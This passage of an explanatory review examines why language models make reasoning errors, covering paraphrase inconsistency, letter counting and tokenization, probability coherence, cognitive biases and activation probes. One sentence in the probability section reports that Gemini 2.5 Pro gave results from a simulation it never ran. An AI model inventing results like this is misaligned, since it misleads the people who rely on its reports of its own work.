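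The majority figures are more reliable because one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter filter that required GPT-5 to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. Without extended reasoning, the share of GSM8K questions on which Qwen3-32B's original and majority results differed fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the inconsistency.

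These results also count against memorisation as the whole explanation. A model that had only memorised the published questions should do worse whenever the wording changes. But among the GSM8K questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong in the original wording with reasoning on, the majority answer was right 15.9% of the time. Faghih and colleagues interpret such recoveries as evidence that a model has knowledge it can't always retrieve. That may be true, but a model that is unsure of an answer will also get some wordings right by luck.

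Reasoning did not make answers more consistent on every test. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the original and majority results differed for 15.0% of questions when Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning and for 20.5% when it reasoned. The model was right on only about 4% of these questions, so nearly all the changes were between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Reasoning seems to have made the model less consistent about whether to guess.

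When randomness is switched off, any change in the answer must come from the wording, but the experimenter can't see how much the probabilities shifted. Suppose a model gives the right answer to the original question with a probability of 51% and a particular wrong one with 49%. Almost any rewording could reverse the order, and an experimenter who looks only at the top answer would see it switch from right to wrong. Drawing many samples for each wording, with randomness on, would show the size of the shift. If a slight shift changed the top answer, the model was already nearly undecided. If the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 5%, something in the new wording has led the model to treat the question as a different one.

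## Is miscounting the letters in a word a reasoning error?

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it, and the position of the cuts may cause errors. The best-known example is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answer is three, but for a long time even the largest models answered two. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the popular explanation that a model receives only a number for each token, so it can't reason about the letters inside. If that is right, the miscount comes from the form of the input rather than from faulty reasoning.

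### From letters to tokens

Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts*, the procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text). It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

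Suppose the text contains only the words "raw", "straw" and "rat". The pair "r" and "a" occurs three times, more than any other, so "ra" becomes a token. The most common pair is now "ra" and "w", which occurs twice, so "raw" becomes a token. If the procedure stops there, the tokenizer will split "straw" into "s", "t" and "raw". It applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so identical text produces identical tokens.

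*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry". A capital letter, or a space or punctuation mark before the word, can change the split, and the paper lists sixteen variants that together use 22 different tokens. The input doesn't show that "str" contains an r, so a model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text.

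To count the r's in a word, a model must know how to spell each token, use that spelling (for example, by listing the letters), and keep a tally. A failure at any of these steps could produce a wrong count.

### Do models know how their tokens are spelled?

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, looked for information about spelling in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The probes scored 93.7 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, and 48.4 with random embeddings. A perfect score is 100, and guessing gets about 50.

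Models can pick up spelling indirectly. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs has also learned something about their letters. Tokenizers also split related words in different ways, which probably helps. But these probes tested only whether a letter was present, and knowing that "berry" contains an r is not enough to count the r's in "strawberry".

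*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that models could spell out single tokens even though the tokens' embeddings did not contain all of the letters, so later layers apparently fill in the rest. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models and could recover a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens in every one, even when the prompt did not ask about spelling. About 70% of that information was already in the embedding.

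It is less certain that models also represent the right count internally. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count a letter in a word and answer in a single pass. The right answers were split evenly among one, two and three, and the models did little better than chance. Most Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" nearly every time. Yet probes on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time.

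Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer but fail to express it. But a probe can reach high accuracy even if the model hasn't counted. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detects length will often predict the count correctly. Acharya and colleagues found that they could measure information about counts only after choosing words for which such shortcuts didn't help. The signal was then small for the count they examined most closely, the number of different letters in a word. These experiments are good evidence that models encode a lot about spelling, but weaker evidence that they have already counted the letters.

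### Which words go wrong?

If most of the errors occur because tokens hide the letters, the way a word is split into tokens should predict them. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight models and 10,000 words. Each model had to report how many times each letter appears in a word, without showing any working. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

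Rare words were no harder than common ones, and models seldom reported a letter that the word did not contain. The errors came mainly from repeated letters, which the models tended to undercount. The number of repeated letters in a word predicted errors much better than the number of tokens did, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.72 compared with 0.14 to 0.30.

A model that knows only which letters each token contains would count two r's in "strawberry", one in "str" and one in "berry". It should have trouble with a double letter inside one token but not with the same letter appearing in two separate tokens. Fu and colleagues found about the same error rate in both cases, so missing repeats within a token can't be the usual cause. They concluded that the main difficulty is the counting itself. They also suggested that models may lean towards answering zero or one because most letters occur that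 often in a word, which fits the Gemma and Qwen models' tendency to answer "1".

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found a similar pattern with seven models that could reply only with a number. Accuracy on letter counts averaged 77.3%, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to counting accuracy, but the models made more errors when the letter occurred more times. They did much worse at locating letters, giving the right position for a letter's last occurrence only 32.4% of the time. On this task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, so long tokens seem to interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it. Counting may also look easier than it is, because a guess of one is often right.

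In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the errors to tokenization. They asked eight open models to count all the letters in a word, among other tasks. Without reasoning or solved examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This is hard to interpret because words with more tokens are also longer. Their comparison with random strings controls for length, since the strings were as long as the English words but split into smaller tokens (about 1.9 letters each, compared with 3.2). Only 25 of the 197 comparisons across all tasks showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Familiarity would have favoured the English words, so smaller tokens probably help.

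### Making the letters visible

An experimenter can also intervene on each possible cause. The simplest intervention is to have the model spell the word first. The *Primer* describes asking ChatGPT to list the letters of "strawberry" and then count the r's in its list, which produced the right answer with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The weights had not changed, so the original error was resource-limited. The model could spell the word and count to three, but didn't combine the two when it answered at once. (The person asking did supply the plan.)

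In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) separated the effect of how letters are grouped into tokens from the effect of written working. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters. Some strings ran the letters together, so each token held several. Others put quotation marks and commas around the letters, which made each letter a separate token. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly. The percentage before each arrow is without written working, and the percentage after it is with instructions to update a running count.

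| Input | 10 to 20 letters | 30 to 40 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1 → 45.7 | 6.4 → 2.0 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 → 96.8 | 7.9 → 56.1 |

On short strings, separating the letters or having the model write out its working helped somewhat, and doing both almost eliminated the errors. On long strings, neither change helped much alone. With both, the model still miscounted 44% of the long strings, usually by only one to three letters, which is consistent with sometimes losing its place while counting. The table probably overstates how much tokenization obscures the spelling of ordinary words, since a model has had far more chances to learn the spelling of "berry" than of a chunk like "abaa".

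According to Zhang and colleagues, the failures without written working occur because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. But a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in the class TC⁰, which include counting but not tracking the rearranged cups. They acknowledge theoretical work in which transformers count using weights set by hand. Training doesn't seem to find such weights, so whether a model runs short of steps depends on the method it learned.

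Separating letters with punctuation changes the text as well as the tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, avoided this by changing only how the text was split into tokens. A vocabulary that contains "cat" also contains "c", "a" and "t", so an experimenter can feed a model the single letters instead. When they did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy at counting the most common letter in a word rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, which cut its errors by only about a fifth. This split did not appear in the model's training, which may have limited the gain, but the model performed well with such splits on most other tasks. Many of the remaining errors must come from something other than tokens hiding the letters.

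Rabe and colleagues built the spelling into the embeddings and trained new models with about 800 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. It stayed at zero on writing a word backwards because the models, which had no procedure for reversing the spelling, kept writing the word forwards. These models were tiny by current standards, so we can infer little from the result about what a large model could do with the same information.

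A byte-level model goes further by reading text one byte at a time, without a tokenizer, though it would still have to keep a tally. If such a model, trained on the same text, still miscounted letters, tokens could not be the cause. If it counted well, that would support the tokenization account but not settle the matter for ordinary models, because the byte-level model has different weights and may have learned a different way of counting. Larni and colleagues cite two tokenizer-free models as more robust on character tasks: ByT5, which reads bytes, and CANINE, which reads characters. Rabe and colleagues note the main drawback, which is that byte sequences are much longer than token sequences and so take far more computation.

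A model that can run code can write a one-line program to count the r's in "strawberry", so it doesn't have to spell out the word or keep a tally itself. A correct answer shows that the model understood the question and copied the word correctly, which rules out a misreading as the cause of its earlier errors. It doesn't show that the model can count letters, just as solving the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi didn't show that a small model could play a million moves on its own.

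### The same problem with numbers

Tokens can also interfere with arithmetic. The tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people group them from the right. Singh and Strouse used this example:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

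In the left-hand column, the last group of each addend holds one digit but the last group of the sum holds two, so the groups don't line up. Singh and Strouse forced the grouping in the right-hand column by adding commas. GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of this kind rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, so familiarity alone does not explain why the commas helped. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, which rules out the explanation that added tokens help by giving the model more passes. Zheng and colleagues later changed the grouping without changing the text, and the Llama model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

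GPT-3.5's errors were regular. When the sum had more digits than either number, the model was right only 8.25% of the time. Its wrong answers of the correct length always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, made no difference. When the examples in the prompt showed the model how to rewrite the problem with commas before solving it, it answered almost as accurately as when the problem already had commas. So it had a working method for addition but used a faulty one because of the default grouping. Someone who saw only the errors might well conclude that the model had a faulty rule for addition.

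A regular error therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a sound rule. The model here is better described as having a good procedure for numbers whose groups line up and a faulty one for those whose groups don't. Adding tokens didn't fix the faulty procedure, but rewriting the number let the model use the good one.

### Have newer models solved it?

By late 2025 the leading models answered the original "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues found that small variations could still mislead them. Misspelling the word with an extra r and adding a stray parenthesis made Gemini miscount. Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers trained recent models on the famous question. If so, the misspelled version is like the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used, where models gave the answer to the original riddle. But Rabe and colleagues searched for failures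 and show only a few, so we can't estimate from their examples how often newer models miscount.

Larni and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that the improvement is not confined to famous words. With four solved examples in the prompt, models of about 27 billion parameters or more usually scored at least 90% on four of their tasks, including counting a word's letters and checking whether it contains a given letter. The words included random strings that no model could have memorised. Accuracy at counting all the letters rose from 69.8% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 95.8% for the largest. However, none of the tasks involved counting how often one letter occurs, and the largest models tested had only about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026.

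Reasoning did not help these models consistently. Gemma 4 did equally well with and without it on the tasks it had nearly mastered. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B was better at recognising palindromes when the prompt contained no examples (95.5% compared with 91.9%) but worse when it contained four (88.6% compared with 95.2%), so whether reasoning hurt depended on the prompt. In a more general test of counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that reasoning raised the capacity of two models by 64% and 113%, left two unchanged, and lowered another's by 40%. That last model kept recounting in groups until it reached its token limit, an auxiliary factor rather than a failure to count.

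Every model that Larni and colleagues tested did poorly on one of their tasks. Given a document of 200 to 500 words, the model had to copy out the text between two character positions, such as the 1,200th and the 1,215th. The best score was 6.75%. A short program could do the task at once, but a model that finds the starting point by spelling might have to write out more than a thousand characters without losing count. The failure may therefore have more to do with the length of the task than with ignorance of spelling.

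### Where the fault lies

Models can write out the letters of common words, and doing so can correct a wrong count, so "a limit of the input" is a poor description of the error for ordinary words. Tokenization makes the task harder because a model has to recall letters that a person can see. A model that knew nothing about spelling would be in Norman and Bobrow's data-limited region, where extra working can't help. GPT-4o mini came close to that on the long strings of run-together a's and b's.

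Models seem to miscount letters in familiar words mostly because they don't use spellings they know when they answer immediately, and because they tally repeated letters poorly. Written working helps with both problems, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Many of these errors are resource-limited, because the same weights do better when the model can write out its working. Some are also genuine reasoning errors on the attempt where they occur. For example, a model that answers "1" for every word is following a bad rule, and it would still answer "1" if it applied that rule with more computation. Spelling the word out helps because the model then follows a different rule.

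Confidence in a wrong count would be a further fault. Uzan and Pinter's instructions allowed only a number, so their models couldn't spell out the word or express doubt, and the errors there can't show overconfidence. But a model that is free to write at length, immediately answers "two" and then insists on it has misjudged whether it needs to spell out the word, which is a reliable method. To test for this, an experimenter could ask for a stated confidence with each count and compare words with and without repeated letters. A model that is equally confident about both, but wrong far more often on words with repeated letters, is poor at judging its own limits as well as at counting.

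## Do models break the rules of probability and choice even with room to think?

The probabilities a model states can contradict each other. For example, a model might give a team a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, which add up to 110% instead of 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) shows what this kind of mistake would cost a gambler. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the team wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.10 to get back exactly $1.

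Another simple rule is that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, which is the rule people break in the Linda problem. An event's overall probability must also equal the average of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a newspaper has a 25% chance of being careful, and a factory has a 10% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 40% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40%, or 32.5%. An irrelevant number mentioned beforehand (an anchor) should not change an estimate, and describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost (a frame) should not change a choice.

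### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models of the time, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models could reply only with a number, so they had no room to think. One of the tests relies on the fact that

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

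The models' answers tended to come out above zero, as people's do, though larger models came closer.

Zhu and Griffiths borrowed an explanation from research on people, called the Bayesian Sampler. On this account, a reasoner estimates a probability by drawing N imagined cases and counting how many contain the event, then moves the result towards one half because small samples are unreliable. The average judgment is

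(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

where θ is the underlying probability and β sets the strength of the pull towards one half. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 30% for rain, 20% for cold without rain and 50% for either, which fit together. With N = 8 and β = 1, the judgments are 34%, 26% and 50%, and the sum is off by 10 points. With N = 98 it is off by one. If models work this way, their incoherence is resource-limited, because larger samples would remove nearly all of it.

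The evidence for this account is weak. A model that answers in one pass doesn't literally draw imagined cases, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't rule out a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each sample. A model whose estimates shifted towards 50% for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules on questions about real events, putting each question to the model separately. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's figures. If the model gives a statement a probability of p and its negation a probability of q, the score is

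−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01, the threshold for failure, when they are 50% and 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation test 58% of the time.

Much of this may come from unstable answers rather than a poor grasp of negation. o1-mini's answers to two paraphrases of the same question differed enough to fail the check 56% of the time, and the score treats a gap between paraphrases the same as an equal gap between p and 1 − q. Negating a question therefore made the model barely more inconsistent than rewording it did.

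Paleka and colleagues also built a program that asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts became more consistent on the rule that the program enforced, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass a consistency test without being accurate, since one that answers 50% to everything always passes the negation test. Improving accuracy to make forecasts more consistent may be more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduced their violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests.

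### One conversation or several

A model that gets each question in a new conversation can't see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues tested the effect of this with 30 sets of linked questions about future events. In separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set. These models can evidently apply the rules when they can see their earlier answers. But a model can pass the negation test by subtracting its first answer from 100%, however arbitrary that answer was, so a pass doesn't show that it had a settled belief.

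The size of a measured violation also depends on how the experimenter gets a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the probability was calculated from the model's scores for its first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated the probability itself. The weights were the same, so more than half of the larger figure depends on the method of measurement.

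Filbry and colleagues then tested models with and without reasoning on a harder task. The model had to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the right class at least 30 points less probability than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal, and the remaining errors across models were mostly slips in calculation. Gemma's weights were the same in both conditions, so its failure to update its probabilities correctly without reasoning was resource-limited.

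In a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. When it could run code, its answers came close to the ideal. Not being able to run code explains the wrong probabilities, but not the made-up results.

### Inconsistencies that survive rewording

Current models pass the simplest checks nearly every time. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations of the conjunction rule in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and violation rates of 5% and 10% for two other models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) looked for remaining faults using problems like the one about the newspaper and the factory. Seven models read short records, such as several sources' past accuracy and current reports. In separate calls, each model estimated the overall probability of an event and every term in the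 sum that should equal it.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the sum in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Some questions came in three wordings. As with variance and bias, averaging several answers shrinks a gap that varies around zero as the wording changes, but not one that is always positive or always negative.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
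|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 400 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,900 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7,200 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,400 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 6,700 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap comes from a smaller set of questions and gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly instability, while a good part of Gemini's persisted when the question was reworded. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

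The two most coherent models wrote the least. Since the seven models differ in more than how much they write, Potash also compared wordings of the same question within each model. The gap was the same size under the wording that drew out more reasoning. Raising the effort setting and measuring again would have given stronger evidence, but Potash did not do this, so Gemini's persistent gap could still be resource-limited.

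The gaps were close to zero when the problem was a plain calculation with every number given. They were largest when the prompt described the evidence only in words and the event was a conjunction of several linked claims. On those problems, the gap averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its own sums and Haiku's tended to be higher, so the models don't share a human-like tendency to overrate conjunctions.

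### Why nobody can be coherent about everything

Even a reasoner with sound rules would break the laws of probability somewhere, because the amount of checking grows so fast with the number of propositions. Ten yes-or-no propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and fifty in more than a quadrillion. A set of stated probabilities is coherent only if 100% can be divided among these combinations in a way that reproduces every stated probability.

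If a model is certain of every statement on a long list, each of the form "A or B or not C", its beliefs are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case efficiently, and most computer scientists think none exists. Checking whether arbitrary probabilities are coherent is at least as hard, because it includes this case. A contradiction spread over hundreds of linked beliefs may therefore result from limited computation rather than a reasoning error.

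Limited computation can't excuse a model for giving a statement and its negation probabilities that don't sum to one, since one subtraction reveals the problem. The negation and conjunction rules are useful tests because they are easy to check. But a violation is strong evidence of a reasoning error only if the model had both answers in its context and the violation recurs. Otherwise, the cause could be that its answers vary between runs or that it gave them in separate conversations.

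Putting things in order is also easy to do coherently. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tests models on pairwise comparisons, such as which of two people was born first. A model that assigned each person one birth date, even a wrong one, could never contradict itself. The paper's inconsistency score is the share of comparisons that conflict with one overall ordering. Over three sets of 20 items, it ranged from about 1% to 9.5% for DeepSeek R1 and from 3.7% to 14.7% for o4-mini. Finding the ordering with the fewest conflicts is NP-complete, so the study used an approximation. This can make the scores too high but can't create a contradiction where there is none.

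Ignorance may contribute here, because a model that is unsure of two dates might make a new guess for each pair. It is a less plausible explanation for errors in the study's family-tree task, where the prompt gave ten relationships among eleven people and the model had to infer the rest. Each inference took at most five steps. O4-mini got 2% of the relationships wrong, and R1 got 9.8% wrong. R1 labeled the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another.

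### Anchors, frames and longer reasoning

People's biases are often put down to quick, intuitive judgment that slower thinking could correct. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning has this effect on models. The study used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases:

- anchoring
- framing
- loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains
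- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing course because of what has already gone into it
- availability, or judging by what comes easily to mind
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes

Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the biasing detail, and the model chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls in all. The score for a scenario was

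s = k × (M₁ − M₀)/(n − 1)

where M₁ and M₀ are the average options chosen with and without the detail, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. If an anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16.

Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the models' reasoning did not grow in proportion to the limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at each of them. Reasoning could not be switched off in DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model, and both often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning by the number of tokens a model actually wrote.

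Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning (p = .157), a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison used the same weights with and without reasoning for Claude and GPT-5.1, but different models for DeepSeek and Qwen. No model's bias fell reliably as it wrote more.

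Only anchoring shifted answers in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing reliably shifted them the opposite way, with a score of −0.336. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five scenarios each, the results were not statistically significant. Availability showed no clear effect.

The reversed biases complicate the main result. Kraishan suggests that the reversal of loss aversion, the largest of all at −0.586, is expected from a model that maximises expected value. If so, the correct answers to the two versions of those scenarios differ, and a large score there isn't an error. But those scores still count towards the overall size of bias, which reasoning did not reduce.

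Kraishan also told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring scenarios. Anchoring fell in all five, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a test that counts just the direction of each change cannot give a p-value below .063, so the experiment needs more scenarios before anyone relies on its result.

The tests also covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude, the only model whose reasoning grew steadily with the limit, averaged no more than about 800 tokens on any scenario. No model averaged more than about 3,400, fewer than Opus 5.5 needed for most of its gain in the thermal experiments. Kraishan's results make it unlikely that a few hundred extra tokens remove these biases, but they don't show what many thousands would do.

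Following an anchor isn't always a mistake either. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that GPT-OSS-120B ignored anchors completely when estimating real facts and followed them almost entirely when the quantity was invented. The anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may be reasonable.

### Have the human-like errors gone?

Other human-like errors did disappear quickly. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat colony that doubles every day fills a cave in 60 days, when was the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. GPT-3 models gave tempting answers more often as they grew. The most capable one gave them on 80% of the problems and was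 right on only 5%, while people gave them 55% of the time. The ChatGPT version of GPT-4 never gave them and was right on 96% of the problems.

Written reasoning explains only a little of this change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the GPT-4 version to give the shortest possible answer, it was still right 88% of the time. Telling the older model to use algebra cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%, but it mostly made different mistakes instead and was right only 28% of the time.

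Familiarity with the problems may better explain the newer models' improvement. The problems followed a few fixed patterns, which the older model could learn from solved examples in the prompt. On problems like the one about the bats, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples. ChatGPT's training may have included many such problems. But memorised patterns explain less well why the newer models also did far better on 50 trick questions with little in common, such as one that wrongly places Barcelona's Sagrada Família in another city. The older model caught 18% of the false assumptions, and the GPT-4 version caught 88%.

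*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested familiarity more directly by disguising classic probability puzzles. Models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on the disguised versions. One disguise reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a losing prize, and switching doors doubles the chance of winning a car. In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door and reveals the ordinary sheep. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the special sheep, but only half as likely if they had picked the car. Staying therefore wins two times out of three, but several models recommended switching.

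Familiarity evidently explains part of the earlier success, though some disguises may also have made the puzzles harder. Models without extended reasoning did worst on the disguised puzzles, so more reasoning partly made up for the lack of familiarity. On the study's 20 counterintuitive problems, models averaged 59%, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, reached 84%. Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners, but 20 problems are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

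A model that recognises a test can also make a human-like error that it would not otherwise make. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person hears several others give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and then has to answer. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as an ordinary task. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed the group 83.3% of the time, in some cases after stating the correct length. Its wrong answers therefore reflect what it had learned about Asch's results more than how it reasons.

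## What does the inside of a model show about errors that persist?

When GPT-OSS-120B stated the correct length of a line and then gave the group's wrong answer, its written reasoning showed that it had the right information. Most errors don't come with this kind of evidence. For example, if a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state, the answer alone doesn't show what caused the error.

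A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State may never have learned that the capital is Olympia. It may have learned this but not use it when it answers, or it may follow a faulty procedure, such as naming the city it associates most strongly with the state. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that models that answer "Seattle" still give "Olympia" a high probability, which suggests that in this case they have the knowledge but don't use it. Output probabilities are rarely this informative, so researchers also study activations, the numbers a model calculates while producing its answer.

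### Reading activations and replacing them

Researchers can also train probes, like those that recovered spelling from a model's embeddings, to detect errors. They collect many of a model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and record the activations at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each activation, and its score is the weighted sum. Researchers then test the probe on new questions, often using AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

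A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to the answer's correctness, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with correctness, as word length correlates with letter counts. A failed probe shows less, because the information could be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a model "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and separately "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then ran the first problem again but replaced the activations of one component with those it had produced for the second. They measured the effect as

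E = ½ × { [P\*(38) − P(38)] / P(38) + [P(158) − P\*(158)] / P\*(158) }

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. If the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%, E is ½ × (2 + 1), or 1.5. A large effect shows that the component matters for this problem, but not what it calculates. A small effect doesn't prove that the component does nothing, since another one may do the same job.

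Both methods need access to a model's activations. Most of the experiments therefore use small open models, usually without extended reasoning.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", in one. A probe trained on other questions gave "Blaenavon" the highest score.

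The researchers repeated this for many trivia questions. On questions where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples but the right answer also appeared, the probe picked the right answer 53% of the time. The model's top-scoring answer was right 11% of the time, and a majority vote was never right because of how they chose the questions. The 53% is less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss between Caerleon and Blaenavon would also be right half the time. The study had no baseline that picked at random among the different answers.

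Across all the trivia questions, the probe was only slightly more accurate than voting, at 71% compared with 67%. It did worse than voting on questions that the model usually got right, at 89% compared with 99%. Probes trained on one kind of task rarely beat simple output probabilities on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have no single internal signal for truth.

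*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If one right answer outscores three of four wrong ones, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.75. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities, including the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

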